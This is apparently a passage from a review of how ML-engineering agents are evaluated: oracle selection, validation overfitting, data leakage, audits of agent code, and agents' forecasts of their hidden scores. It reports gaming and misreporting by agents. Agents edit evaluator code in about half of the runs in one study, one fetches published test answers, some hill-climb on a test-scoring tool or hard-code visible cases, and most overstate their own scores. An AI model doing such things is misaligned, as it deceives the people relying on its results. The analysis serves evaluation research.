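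The evidence for that difference is weaker than the evidence for the gain from oracle selection. An experimenter can apply oracle selection to finished runs, so the candidates are the same as in the normal condition, but guiding the search with test scores requires new runs. If each condition had 440 runs, the difference between two medal rates would have a standard error of up to about 3 points. The evolutionary and tree-search agents could therefore also benefit slightly from better guidance.

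Using test scores throughout also turns the official test set into a reused validation set, so some of the greedy agents' extra gain may come from overfitting to the test examples.

### Apparent and true medal rates over time

Toledo and colleagues also tracked what would have happened if each run had stopped earlier. At each point they compared the agent's current choice with the medal threshold, using its validation score to compute an apparent medal rate and its test score to compute a true one. For AIDE, the apparent rate kept rising over the 24 hours, while the true rate levelled off and fell slightly. The three agents with revised prompts had smaller gaps between the two rates.

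They then repeated the experiment with 10 runs per task and extended it to 90 hours. AIDE's true medal rate levelled off. The true rates of the greedy agent with revised prompts and the tree-search agent rose at a similar pace until about hour 50, when the tree-search agent's rate began to fall. The greedy agent's rate peaked at about 53 per cent, then fell too. Both agents' apparent rates kept rising, and the gap between their apparent and true rates eventually became about as large as AIDE's.

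The rising apparent rate is weak evidence of a problem, because the highest validation score becomes more inflated as the number of scores grows, even in a sound search. The flat true rate is also ambiguous, since the agent may have run out of useful ideas.

A falling true rate is more informative because it means that agents replaced better candidates with worse ones. This shouldn't happen on average if each new leader wins a fair comparison. Toledo and colleagues call this overfitting, whereas Hambardzumyan and colleagues later attributed it to noisy and inconsistent evaluation. The falls may be partly chance, because with 10 runs on each of 22 tasks, the medal rate has a standard error of up to about 3 points. But successive points on a curve come from the same runs, so they are easier to compare than results from separate sets of runs.

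### Submitting the best three

Toledo and colleagues took the $k$ candidates with the highest validation scores in each run and recorded the best test score among them, to see how far down the validation ranking the good candidates were. For comparison, they did the same with $k$ randomly chosen candidates.

Three submissions were enough to gain an additional 10 per cent, which appears to mean 10 percentage points of medal rate, as it does elsewhere in the article. This is close to the full gain from oracle selection. The top candidates by validation score also did better than random ones. Validation scores therefore separated strong candidates from weak ones well but ranked the strongest few poorly.

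An agent can't use this method on MLE-bench. The method requires scoring all three submissions on the test labels and keeping the best, but the benchmark accepts only one file and returns no score. The agent would need another way to choose among the three.

The agent could test the three shortlisted candidates more carefully, for example by repeating cross-validation on several new partitions or by scoring them on labelled examples it had kept out of the search. This would probably recover only part of the 10 points, because the new scores would also be noisy and the candidates may be nearly equal. Some of the 10 points may also have come from luck on the test set, which better validation could not recover.

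### How much of the gain is luck

Oracle selection improves the measured result even when all the candidates are equally good. For candidate $i$, write the official test score as $t_i = a_i + u_i$. Here $a_i$ is the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar examples, and $u_i$ is its luck on the examples that happen to be in the test set. If the agent submits $c$ and the oracle picks $b$, the selection gap is

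$$t_b-t_c=(a_b-a_c)+(u_b-u_c).$$

The agent chose $c$ without the test labels, so $u_c$ averages zero. The oracle selects for high test scores, which can come from luck, so $u_b$ is positive on average and only the first bracket is a real loss.

Suppose a run produces four candidates, each with a true accuracy of 80 per cent. The official test set has 500 examples, so each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. The last column gives scores on a second test set of 500 examples, which nobody used for selection.

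| Candidate | Validation | Official test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 82.4 | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| Q | 80.6 | 81.8 | 79.8 |
| R | 79.2 | 80.4 | 81.0 |
| S | 78.8 | 78.2 | 79.0 |

The agent submits P, which scores 79.6 on the official test set. The oracle picks Q, which scores 81.8, so the agent appears to have lost 2.2 points. On the second test set, Q scores 0.4 points less than P. Over many such runs with independent errors, the gap would average about 1.8 points on the official test set and zero on the second.

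If Q really were 2 points better than P, it would on average keep that lead on the second test set. An experimenter can therefore separate luck from a real loss by letting the oracle choose on one test set and comparing its choice with the agent's on another. A single run is too noisy to show the real difference between the two choices, but the average over many runs estimates it.

This check may not require new data. The experimenter could randomly split the official test set in half, choose a candidate on one half and score it on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. Scores on half the test set are about 1.4 times as noisy as scores on the full set, so the oracle would choose less well and the result would understate what a perfect selector could gain. Toledo and colleagues chose and scored candidates with the same test labels, so their 9 to 13 points include both real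 losses and luck, in unknown proportions.

### Medal thresholds magnify small differences

Luck can have a much larger effect on medals than on scores. In the example with four equal candidates, suppose a bronze medal requires 81.5 per cent, which each candidate has a 20 per cent chance of reaching by luck. If their errors are independent, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one of the four reaches it, so oracle selection would almost triple the medal rate even though the agent never made a bad choice. Submitting three of the four would give a medal rate of 49 per cent. Candidates from the same run usually make many of the same mistakes, which weakens the effect. With a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, oracle selection raises the medal rate from 20 to 36 per cent.

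Even that 16-point rise is larger than the gains Toledo and colleagues measured. But it applies only when the candidates are close to the threshold. If they were all 10 points above it or all 10 points below it, oracle selection would add no medals.

When Toledo and colleagues later ran their greedy agent with OpenAI's o3 model, it won a medal in every run on two of the 22 tasks, in no run on five, and in only some runs on the other 15. Luck could therefore affect the results considerably. A gain of 10 percentage points amounts to about two extra medals per pass through the 22 tasks.

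The falling true medal rates in the 90-hour runs are better evidence of a real loss than the distance to the oracle, because choosing by validation score doesn't favour candidates that were lucky on the test set. The distance to the oracle can grow during a run even if the agent's choices remain sound, because the oracle's best score can never fall and every additional candidate gives it another chance of a lucky result.

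### Newer agents

Brilliantov and colleagues used a newer language model and tested several ways of adding agents to Malena, their single-session agent, on 14 MLE-bench tasks. The table gives the result of submitting the candidate with the best self-reported score, then the result of oracle selection.

| Arrangement | Percentile rank (self / oracle) | Medal rate, % (self / oracle) |
|---|---|---|
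| One session | 66.5 / 69.3 | 55.7 / 60.4 |
| One session that can delegate work | 63.6 / 67.4 | 45.2 / 47.0 |
| Three separate sessions | 67.8 / 71.8 | 52.4 / 60.7 |
| Three sessions that exchange messages | 58.9 / 68.6 | 33.3 / 53.0 |

With one session, oracle selection raised the medal rate by 4.7 points, compared with 9 to 13 points for the older agents. The models, tasks and working methods all differ, so the smaller gain doesn't show that agents have become better at choosing.

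Running three separate sessions raised the percentile rank of the oracle's choice by 2.5 points, but that of the agent's own choice by only 1.3. Some of the oracle's improvement could be luck, since three sessions normally produce more candidates to choose from than one.

When the three sessions could exchange messages, their best candidates were almost as good as those from a single session, but their self-selected submissions were 7.6 percentile points worse. The gap between self-selected and oracle-selected submissions was 9.7 points, compared with 4.0 for three sessions without messages. If both arrangements produced similar numbers of candidates, the oracle had about as many chances of a lucky result in each, so most of the difference should reflect worse choices rather than luck. The experiment doesn't show why messages made the choices worse.

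### A tool that scores submissions against the test labels

Some benchmarks give test scores directly to the agent, whereas the experiments above gave them to the search program or the experimenter. In NatureBench, agents try to match results from published scientific papers and can have an evaluation service score their work as often as they like. When Brilliantov and colleagues used this benchmark, they counted the best score from anywhere in the run, so their results also include oracle selection.

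Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, compared agents with and without such a service. They gave the agents four scientific tasks:

- estimating redshift, a measure related to distance, from images of 20 galaxies;
- deciding whether each of 613 DNA sequences is a promoter, a region that helps switch a gene on;
- predicting how 300 RNA molecules fold;
- answering 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy.

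For each task, the agent's computer contained a specialist model that other scientists had published. The agent had to find it, work out how to run it and submit predictions within 5, 10 or 20 minutes. The researchers also varied how much information the agent received, whether it reasoned between steps, and how firmly the prompt told it to check its work.

Their main outcome measure, gap closed, is

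$$G=\frac{S-B}{R-B},$$

where $S$ is the agent's score, $B$ is the score of the language model answering directly, and $R$ is the score the researchers got from the specialist model. A value of 0 means the agent did no better than the language model alone, and 1 means it matched the specialist. In the main experiments on RNA folding, the average agent scored 0.628, the language model alone scored 0 and the specialist scored 0.735. The agent therefore closed 0.628/0.735, or about 85 per cent, of the gap.

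This measure can make poor results look good. On the redshift task, the metric is $R^2$, which is 0 for a method that always predicts the average. The language model alone scored −2.701 and the specialist 0.753. The agents' mean score was −0.109, worse than always predicting the average, yet it closed 75 per cent of the gap between those two scores because the language model's score was so low.

Wiedmann and colleagues let the agent call a tool at any time to score its current submission against the correct test answers. They ran two language models with and without the tool, including 4,800 runs with it. The table averages the results over the redshift, DNA and RNA tasks.

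| | Qwen3.5-122B | Step-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gap closed, without the tool | 0.822 | 0.865 |
| Gap closed, with the tool | 0.923 | 0.889 |
| Gap closed, with the tool, excluding suspected hill-climbing | 0.922 | 0.878 |
| Overestimate of own score, without the tool | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Overestimate of own score, with the tool | 0.002 | 0.026 |
| Cost per run, without and with the tool | $0.25, $0.36 | $0.13, $0.18 |

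The overestimate is the agent's predicted score minus its actual score, divided by the gap between the language model's and the specialist's scores. It was bound to shrink, because an agent that has just called the tool can repeat the number it returned.

An agent could also use the tool to search for the right answers by changing its predictions and keeping whatever raises the score. Wiedmann and colleagues flagged a run as likely hill-climbing if the agent called the tool at least five times and at least half of the repeat calls came after it edited files without rerunning any code. They flagged 210 of the 4,800 runs, or 4.4 per cent. Most were on the redshift task, where some agents called the tool up to 111 times in a run while adjusting the last step of the prediction. With only 20 galaxies, such adjustments can easily fit chance patterns in the test set.

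They conclude that excluding the flagged runs barely changes the results. That is true for Qwen, but for Step the exclusion cuts a small gain almost in half, from 0.024 to 0.013. The rule also misses some hill-climbing on the test labels. It doesn't flag an agent that retrains its model after every call and keeps the best version, because the agent reruns its code each time.

In about three-quarters of runs, agents without the tool checked only that the answer was in the right format, so they had no estimate of their performance. Firmer instructions to verify the answer hardly changed this. Much of the gain may therefore come from agents noticing that their code was producing poor predictions, which a simple validation split could also have revealed where labelled data was available. The experiment doesn't compare test scores with validation scores, so it can't show how much agents lose by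 trusting a misleading split.

Access to test scores helped the agents only a little on the astronomy questions. The specialist model for this task got 67.1 per cent of the questions right, while a modern language model answering directly got 96.7 per cent. The agents should have ignored the specialist, but 99.8 per cent of runs in the main experiments used it. With the scoring tool, accuracy rose from 70.7 to 72.5 per cent for Qwen and from 67.7 to 72.1 per cent for Step. The agents could learn from the tool that more than a quarter of their answers were wrong, but most still didn't find the better approach of answering the questions themselves.

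## Audits of agents' evaluation code

Experiments with test scores measure how many medals agents lose, but not which mistakes in their code caused the losses. Finding those mistakes requires reading the scripts and logs or writing a program to check them, and one such reading uncovered a script that gave itself a perfect score.

### A log loss of exactly zero

Hambardzumyan and colleagues found the script in a run on MLE-bench's LMSYS Chatbot Arena competition. People had compared answers from two chatbots, and the agent's model had to predict the probability that a person preferred the first, preferred the second or called it a tie. The official metric is log loss,

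$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better. A model that always gives each outcome a third scores ln 3, or about 1.10. To score 0, a model would have to be certain and right every time.

The agent's script stored the true outcomes as text, such as "winner_model_a". A comment beside that line gave them as the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and a later line passed those numbers to scikit-learn's log-loss function as the list of valid labels. The function adds a penalty only for outcomes that match a label on the list. None of the text labels matched, so it returned 0.0 for any predictions, without an error message. In the researchers' demonstration, the model gives the true outcome a probability of 0.3 in all three examples. The correct log loss is 1.20, but the function returns 0.0.

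The search ranked this script first, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues call the underlying model unremarkable.

A single false score like this can do more harm than many small errors. In the earlier example, 50 candidates have true accuracies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and sampling noise from 2,000 validation examples makes the agent's choice on average 0.57 points worse than the best candidate. If a bug instead gives a perfect score to one candidate at random, the agent submits that candidate, which is on average 2.25 points worse than the best. No later candidate can beat a perfect score, so the agent also loses any improvement the rest of the search would have found. Scripts that build on the faulty one will probably copy its evaluation code and get perfect scores too, so the agent can't tell which of them are improvements.

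A less greedy search limits the damage. AIRA2 picks each parent script by rank, giving the candidate ranked $r$ out of $N$ a chance proportional to $(N-r+1)^5$. With 20 candidates, the top one gets 26 per cent of the picks, however large its lead. But if the search relied on self-reported scores, a script with a false zero would keep that share for as long as it ranked first.

Longer searches are more likely to include such a bug. If one script in 100 has one, a run of 50 independent scripts has a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one, and a run of 200 has an 87 per cent chance. The agent would have caught this bug with a quick test, by scoring some deliberately bad predictions and checking that the metric gave a bad result.

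### Features built from the answer

Unlike the log-loss script, which computed the metric wrongly, a script can compute the metric correctly for a model that had access to the answers. *ML2B* (Trofimova, Shamina and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can write machine-learning pipelines from task descriptions in 14 languages. One of the failed scripts in the paper, written by GPT-4.1-mini, was meant to predict the air pressure in a ventilator at each moment of a breath.

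The script built lag features, which copy a column's value from earlier moments. This is reasonable for the ventilator's settings, but the script also did it for the pressure, which the model has to predict. If the pressure at four successive moments is 6, 9, 13 and 16, the model gets 13 as an input when predicting 16. This helps a great deal in training because pressure changes gradually, but for a new breath the earlier pressures are unknown too.

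The script stopped with a missing-column error when the benchmark ran it on data without a pressure column. According to a comment in the script, pressure is unavailable in that data and the lags could be filled with zeros, but the code reads the missing column before it fills anything. Without that mistake, the script would have run, but a model that relied on the previous pressure would have received zero every time.

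The crash at least made the problem visible. If an agent had split the labelled table after building these features, both parts would have contained real pressures, and the validation score would have looked excellent. This script imports functions for splitting and scoring but never calls them.

Trofimova and colleagues also checked 2,520 submissions with a program that traces how data flows through code. It flagged fewer than 10 per cent of them. The researchers dismissed 114 of the flagged submissions, roughly half, as false alarms, which left about 100, or 4 per cent of all submissions.

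The 4 per cent figure is an unreliable estimate of how often these agents leaked information. Some of the remaining cases may be harmless, since Sharma found that standardizing columns on all rows barely changed scores. The researchers may also have missed cases. They dismissed 81 flags because the flagged code was in the training function, which never receives the prediction data, but the ventilator script leaked its target inside that function.

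### Variables from after the prediction

In hospital records, a column that leaks the outcome is usually present in both the training and the test data, so the code runs without an error. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Its largest dataset covers 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals, with a death rate of 0.52 per cent. The prediction has to be made on admission, when a doctor knows which illnesses the patient arrived with, but the records also contain later complications, procedures and the length of the stay.

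The researchers labelled each column 1 if its value is known at prediction time and 0 if it isn't. A feature that combines several columns gets the lowest of their labels, so a risk score computed from age (1) and length of stay (0) gets 0. Their checker reports a leak if the agent selects any feature labelled 0 or any constructed feature whose source columns the agent hasn't declared. To measure the leak's effect, they fit the agent's pipeline with its chosen columns, then refit it without the invalid ones.

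One agent used Qwen2.5 14B, which ran locally because the records could not leave the hospitals' systems. The agent's AUPRC was 0.28 with the invalid columns and 0.14 without them. When the researchers told the agent to predict at admission, it dropped those columns.

AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve. To calculate it, one ranks the patients by predicted risk, finds the share of patients up to each death who died, and averages these shares. A random ranking scores about the same as the death rate, here 0.005, so a model that scores 0.14 still ranks patients much better than chance.

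When deaths are rare, two models can have similar ROC AUCs but very different AUPRCs. Suppose 5 of 1,000 patients die. A model that ranks those five first scores 1 on both measures. A model that ranks 20 survivors above them still has an ROC AUC of 0.98, but its AUPRC is 0.13. On a second dataset, with 430,731 admissions to one hospital, the leaking columns raised AUPRC by 0.38 but ROC AUC by only 0.07.

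Comparing validation and test scores would not have exposed this leak, because the invalid columns are in both sets, like the username column in the pizza data.

Bao and colleagues also tested hosted models on synthetic hospital data with known leaks. The table shows in how many of ten runs the agent used an unavailable variable. Each row down to the warning adds one instruction to the row above.

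| Instruction | DeepSeek-chat, August 2026 | GPT-4o, August 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | GPT-6-astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize ROC AUC | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Predict at admission, using no later information | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning that a checker will look for leaks | 5 | 0 | not run | not run |
| Checker's feedback and a chance to revise | 0 | 0 | not run | not run |

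It is hard to blame the agents for the first row, because nobody had told them when the prediction would be made. Bao and colleagues describe the problem as a badly specified objective. They got the same result without a language model. A simple program that kept adding whichever column most improved the validation score chose every leaking column in all ten trials.

The two September models followed the instruction in every run. With zero violations in ten runs, the 95 per cent interval still allows a true violation rate of up to 31 per cent. In a separate chat test, Claude Fable 5.1 used no unavailable variables with or without the instruction.

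An auditor can't rely on column names to find such leaks. When the researchers gave the leaking columns harmless-sounding names, a filter based on a list of forbidden names went from catching all ten leaks to catching none. The checker that traces sources still caught all ten, but it depends on the agent to declare those sources accurately, and independent clinicians have not yet validated its rules.

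### Reading the code behind record results

Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent research, and it beat the best recorded results on 11. They then read all the solution code by hand and found no problems with six of those results.

For FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had obtained the published test answers and scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a previous best of 0.78. On a task about what pronouns refer to, all three runs that beat the record had trained on examples that AIRS-Bench uses as its test set. On a programming task, the agent used a language model that had probably seen the test problems in its own training. The audit couldn't confirm this from the agent's code, which doesn't show what a downloaded model was trained on.

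The other two results came from tasks that compare pairs of sentences. The agent had picked models that other people had already trained on nearly the same task. Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't count this as explicit leakage, but they attribute most of the performance to the earlier training.

AIRA2 hides the validation labels from its agents, but this doesn't help when the answers are on the internet. The audit also involved judgement. Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that they found at least one concern with every record on a language or programming task, but Winogrande, one of their six clean results, is a language task.

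### Edits to the scoring code

An agent that can edit the scoring program can raise its reported score without changing the model. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measures how often this happens. The tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs and judging the sentiment of short texts. The two language models, TinyLlama 1.1B and Qwen1.5 7B, are very small by current standards. The prompts asked for a better score and did not suggest changing the scoring program.

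Atinafu and Cohen logged every edit and every file opened during training. They also compared the reported score with one from a reference program. Whenever the evaluator was locked, the reference program ran from an untouched outside copy. Each model completed 240 runs under each set of restrictions.

The agents tried to alter the evaluation code in about half of the runs. About half of the runs ended with a compromised score when the agents could edit the code, and none did after the researchers locked the evaluator. The logs show no attempts to open test files during training, but the logs may not include files opened by a separate process.

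Locking the evaluator increased the median running time by 25 to 31 per cent. In control runs where the agent made no edits, the full set of protections added only about 2 per cent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra rounds of evaluation that active agents trigger.

Half the runs used one agent design and half used another, so the 50 per cent figure could mean that one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did. Any edit to the main evaluation file also counts as an "attempt", whatever its purpose.

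Even in the control runs, the reported and reference scores differed in 7 of 120 cases for TinyLlama and 4 of 120 for Qwen. These runs contained no edits, so tampering could not have caused the differences, and the researchers therefore label such mismatches inconclusive. They count a run as tampering only if there is also evidence that the evaluator changed.

When Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks, locking the scoring code stopped tampering but left test data leakage possible in every run. Blocking access to the test files stopped the leakage but not the tampering. Stopping both attacks required both protections.

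### Entrants who used the MLE-bench grader

An agent's developers can also give it test scores. Teams on the MLE-bench leaderboard prepare the data and run the grading code themselves, so they have the test labels.

hundredwz (February 2026) submitted results for LoongFlow, an agent framework with public code, in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. Another user objected that the code graded each candidate against the true test answers and used the score to guide the search. A third pointed out that nobody could check other entries for this if their code wasn't public. A maintainer replied that source code and full details of the method were not required, and accepted the entry.

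Chan and colleagues have since added a "Known Leakage" column to the leaderboard. They marked LoongFlow, which had a medal rate of 62.7 per cent, and Disarray, which had the highest rate, 77.8 per cent. According to a footnote, the marks are based on entrants' own statements that their agents use leaked test labels. The mark therefore supports the objection to LoongFlow, but the lack of a mark on another entry means only that its team has not reported leakage. When they added the column, 12 of the 26 entries, including seven of the top ten, had no public source code.

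The effect on LoongFlow's medal rate is unknown. In Toledo and colleagues' experiments with other agents, using test scores throughout added 9 to 17 percentage points.

The maintainers paused new submissions in April 2026, according to warlockee (2026), who submitted *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* during the pause. The entry includes a declaration that the agent received no signals from the test set. The 90.91 per cent comes from 20 medals in 22 competitions, but the 22 are not the official Lite set. They omit the taxi-fare task, where the run won no medal, and include Spaceship Titanic, where it won gold. On the official set the count would be 19 medals, or 86.4 per cent. Warlockee blames the missing taxi medal on a fault in the grader.

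### Bugs, carelessness and deliberate inflation

An auditor can often see from the code how a score went wrong, but also needs evidence of what the agent knew to distinguish an honest bug from careless leakage or deliberate inflation.

The log-loss script looks like an honest bug, because its comment lists the same label numbers that the later line relies on. The ventilator script looks careless, because the agent noted in a comment that the pressure would be missing. The FinQA result is hard to explain as an accident, because the agent had to obtain the answers and match them to the test questions. But its code doesn't show whether it saw this as breaking a rule.

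Explicit instructions make such cases easier to judge. An agent that uses length of stay after being told to predict at admission has either misunderstood or ignored the instruction, and a full log might show which. Bao and colleagues no longer have the raw logs for DeepSeek-chat's nine violations in August, so nobody can check which explanation applies to them.

Selecting scripts by score can make honest bugs look deliberate. Suppose ten scripts each contain an honest bug, which raises the score in five of them and lowers it in the other five. A search that keeps the highest score discards the five with lowered scores, so an auditor who reads only submitted scripts will find only bugs that raise the score. To judge intent fairly, the auditor also needs to see the discarded scripts.

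The final script may be identical whether an agent inflated its score deliberately or through a bug, so the most useful part of the log is the agent's response to an implausible score. If the agent investigated the score or never noticed the problem, a bug is the more likely explanation. If it wrote that the score was wrong and submitted the candidate anyway, the inflation was deliberate.

### From cases to rates

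These audits show that the failures occur and how, but they don't give a failure rate for current frontier agents on ordinary tasks. The log-loss bug is a single case, and the models in ML2B and RewardHackingAgents are old or very small. GPT-6-astra's ten leaks in ten runs are recent, but the researchers had filled that task with leaking variables and didn't give the agent a prediction time.

The share of scripts that an audit finds to have a bug also depends on which scripts it checks. If one script in 100 has a bug that guarantees a perfect score, an audit of every script will find it in 1 per cent of them. But if an agent writes 50 scripts in each search and submits the one with the highest score, an audit of the submitted scripts will find the bug in about 40 per cent. AIRS-Bench's figure of five questionable results out of 11 has a similar bias, because it covers only results that beat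 a record, and an agent that has found the answers is more likely to beat one.

To estimate the failure rate of frontier agents, auditors would need a random sample of ordinary runs with complete logs, and a definition of failure fixed in advance. If they found no failures in 60 runs, the 95 per cent interval would still extend to about 6 per cent. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, they would need about 370 runs without a failure. A program could screen the logs first, but people would have to read every run it flagged, and some of the rest to find out how many failures it missed.

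## Agents' forecasts compared with their hidden results

An inflated validation score does less harm if the agent knows roughly how inflated it is, because the agent can then lower its forecast or warn the user. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know this by asking 14 models to forecast how their work on long engineering tasks would score on unseen cases. Every model's forecasts were too high on average.

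### Scores and forecasts in OWE-Bench

The benchmark has 26 tasks: eight in software engineering, five in physical engineering, six in machine learning and seven in scientific computing. An agent might have to speed up a database, design an electric aircraft or train a language model to solve chess puzzles. Agents have 4 to 18 hours, depending on the task. Each model made eight separate attempts at every task, for a total of 2,912 attempts across all models.

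The agent can test its work on some provided cases, such as practice programs or example drawings. An outside program grades the final version on hidden cases, which serve as the official test set. If $r$ is the raw result, $b$ the baseline (usually the result of the starting solution) and $c$ an estimate of the best attainable result, the score is

$$100\times\max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{r-b}{c-b}\right)\right).$$

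The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6.

On 21 of the tasks, Cole and colleagues also scored each final version on the provided cases with the same formula. The difference between this validation score and the test score, which they call the deployment gap, averaged 17.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 16.0 to 19.3.

After each run, the model that had done the work read the task instructions and the run's log. In a single call without tools, it then forecast its scores on the provided and hidden cases, with an 80 per cent interval for the hidden score. The prompt pointed out the contrast between the two sets of cases and asked for the main risk, which should have encouraged caution.

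The agents' forecasts of the hidden score were too high by 21 points on average (interval 18 to 25). Each model's average overestimate ranged from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. The agents' 80 per cent intervals contained the hidden score in 55 per cent of runs, and the score was below the interval in 44 per cent.

A forecast of the hidden score can be too high because the agent overestimates its provided score or because it underestimates the gap:

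$$\text{excess in hidden forecast}=\text{excess in provided forecast}+(\text{gap}-\text{expected gap}).$$

Agents expected a gap of 5.5 points, about 12 less than the real one, so the other 9 or so of the 21 points must come from overestimating the provided score. That overestimate is understandable on some tasks, including aircraft design, where the agent can't compute this score itself. But on the 14 tasks where agents forecast their provided scores to within 5 points, they still expected a gap of only 7 points when the real one was 20.

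A forecast made from a log may differ from what the agent believed when it submitted, so the team had Claude Opus 5.5 search every log for estimates made during the run. It found estimates in 89 per cent of runs, and these overstated the hidden score by 25 points, even more than the forecasts made from logs. In about half the runs, the agent mentioned a risk that its work would not generalize, but the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as the others.

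### Choosing among eight attempts

The same provided scores were much better for choosing an attempt than for forecasting its hidden result. For each model and task, Cole and colleagues compared three ways of picking one of the eight attempts. On the hidden cases, a random attempt scored 25.8, the attempt with the best provided score scored 32.2, and the attempt chosen by oracle selection scored 38.0. Choosing by provided score gained 6.4 points over a random choice (interval 5.1 to 7.6), about half of what oracle selection gained.

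| Domain | Tasks | Gap (points) | Gain from choosing by provided score (points) | Share of the oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical engineering | 5 | 13.0 | 10.4 | 71% |
| Machine learning | 5 | 15.2 | 6.9 | 71% |
| Scientific computing | 3 | 22.4 | 2.9 | 48% |
| Software engineering | 8 | 20.1 | 4.9 | 34% |

Choosing among attempts by the agents' own forecasts recovered 41 per cent of the oracle's gain, while using the provided scores on the same attempts recovered 50 per cent.

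The true share is probably higher, since the oracle benefits from luck on the hidden cases. The team tested this on one task, designing cheap concrete frames for buildings, by rescoring the designs on 16 new buildings. On these, the attempts with the best provided scores beat the oracle's original picks by 0.03 on the task's 0-to-1 scale.

Agents also chose their final submissions well. An agent can submit several versions during a run, and the last one counts. In the runs the team checked, the best version would have scored less than 2 points higher than the last.

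Scores that are far too high can still rank attempts well, because an error shared by all the attempts cancels out when they are compared, as in the earlier example with four candidates. In one task, the agent reconstructs machine parts from drawings, and the provided drawings come with the correct parts. Scores on these drawings were 19 points too high, but choosing by them still recovered 68 per cent of the oracle's gain. The agent can learn from the provided cases which version is better, but it would need at least one hidden result to learn the size of the shared error.

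The Quran-verse experiment described earlier is a smaller example. Askarbekuly and colleagues report error scores of 0.044, 0.066 and 0.098 for Claude Code's three runs on the recordings it could optimize against. On the held-out recordings, the same runs scored 0.080, 0.131 and 0.153. The runs ranked in the same order, but their errors were 1.6 to 2 times as large.

Provided scores don't rank attempts reliably when the scores are more wrong for some attempts than for others. In OWE-Bench, 134 of 896 software attempts passed every provided check and then scored zero on the hidden cases. Provided scores also can't rank attempts that all reach the maximum. In a task about detecting faults in machine bearings, every attempt got a perfect score on the provided data, so the agent had no basis for choosing between them. Across the 21 tasks, provided scores tended to recover a smaller share of the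 oracle's gain when the gap between provided and hidden scores was larger (rank correlation −0.81).

### What the 18 points consist of

The 18-point gap can't be applied directly to an agent that splits its own training data. The benchmark supplies the known cases, and on some tasks the hidden cases are deliberately different. The gap therefore reflects both overfitting to the known cases and a change of conditions. The benchmark also excludes tasks on which a frontier agent got two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the ceiling, so the average describes unusually hard tasks.

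Classifying the tasks by how the provided cases relate to the hidden ones gives the most useful evidence for separating the two causes.

| Provided cases | Tasks | Mean gap (points) | Range over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn the same way as the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 | 0.0 to 54.3 |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 | 10.3 to 34.9 |
| Different by design | 8 | 23.8 | −2.6 to 69.9 |

Two tasks, with gaps of 67 and 70 points, dominate the average in the last row, which is 9.0 without them. The first requires detecting bearing faults on machines that are not in the provided data, and the second requires filling in parts of satellite images hidden by clouds in new regions. Agents expected their scores on these tasks to drop by only 15 to 18 points. In one satellite attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 kept a neural network even though it had done worse on a new region.

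Two tasks also account for most of the gap in the first row. The gap was 54 points for compressing a log of database changes and 25 for speeding up MicroPython, a small version of Python. It averaged 2.2 points across the other seven tasks. Of these seven, the chess task is probably the closest to ordinary machine learning, because the agent trains a language model on puzzles and the grader tests it on 1,000 new ones of the same kind. The gap on that task was 0.1 points, and choosing by the provided score recovered 99 per cent of the oracle's gain.

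The MicroPython gap looks like overfitting. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote shortcuts that sped up individual practice programs instead of the language as a whole, and it measured speed only on those programs.

Differences between models are further evidence of overfitting, because all the models faced the same change of conditions. Thirteen models had gaps between 10 and 22 points, but Gemini 4 Argon's was 35. On two tasks that involve rebuilding machine parts, Argon ranked first on the provided parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones. Its gap was also larger than that of every model that outscored it, so the contrast doesn't depend on weak models, which can have small gaps simply because they have few points to lose.

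Cole and colleagues had a more direct control for the concrete buildings. They scored the best-known designs, which the agents had not tuned, on both sets of buildings to see how much the score changed. The gap between the two sets was 0.107 larger for the agents' designs than for the best-known ones on the 0-to-1 scale (interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. The remaining 0.05 or so could be overfitting.

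In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, eleven runs ended with a score of at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. In one of these runs, the coding agent had hard-coded its two visible cases.

Checking more often against the same cases doesn't help much. Cole and colleagues took 192 finished pieces of work and gave a new run of the same model one more hour to improve each. They did this twice, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to test every change and keep the original unless a change proved better. The second instruction raised the share of runs that resubmitted the original from 3 to 18 per cent, but the hidden scores differed by only −0.1 points (interval −1.8 to 1.7). In 80 of the 92 runs that made the work worse, the provided score had stayed level or risen.

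### Holdouts that agents made themselves

*SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lets agents choose their own validation tasks. One of its six tasks is to improve a language model's coding by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from automatic scores. The agent has 12 hours, four GPUs and 655 training tasks. It can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and it must submit one.

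The official score averages the success rates on two sets: 73 development tasks similar to the training tasks, and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix problems in real software projects. Agents could validate on the development tasks even though these counted towards the official score, but the three leading agents held out some of the training tasks instead.

| Agent | Own holdout | Submitted checkpoint | Official score |
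|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 tasks, used in six rounds | step 98 of 111 | 53.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 tasks | update 60 of 81 | 53.0% |
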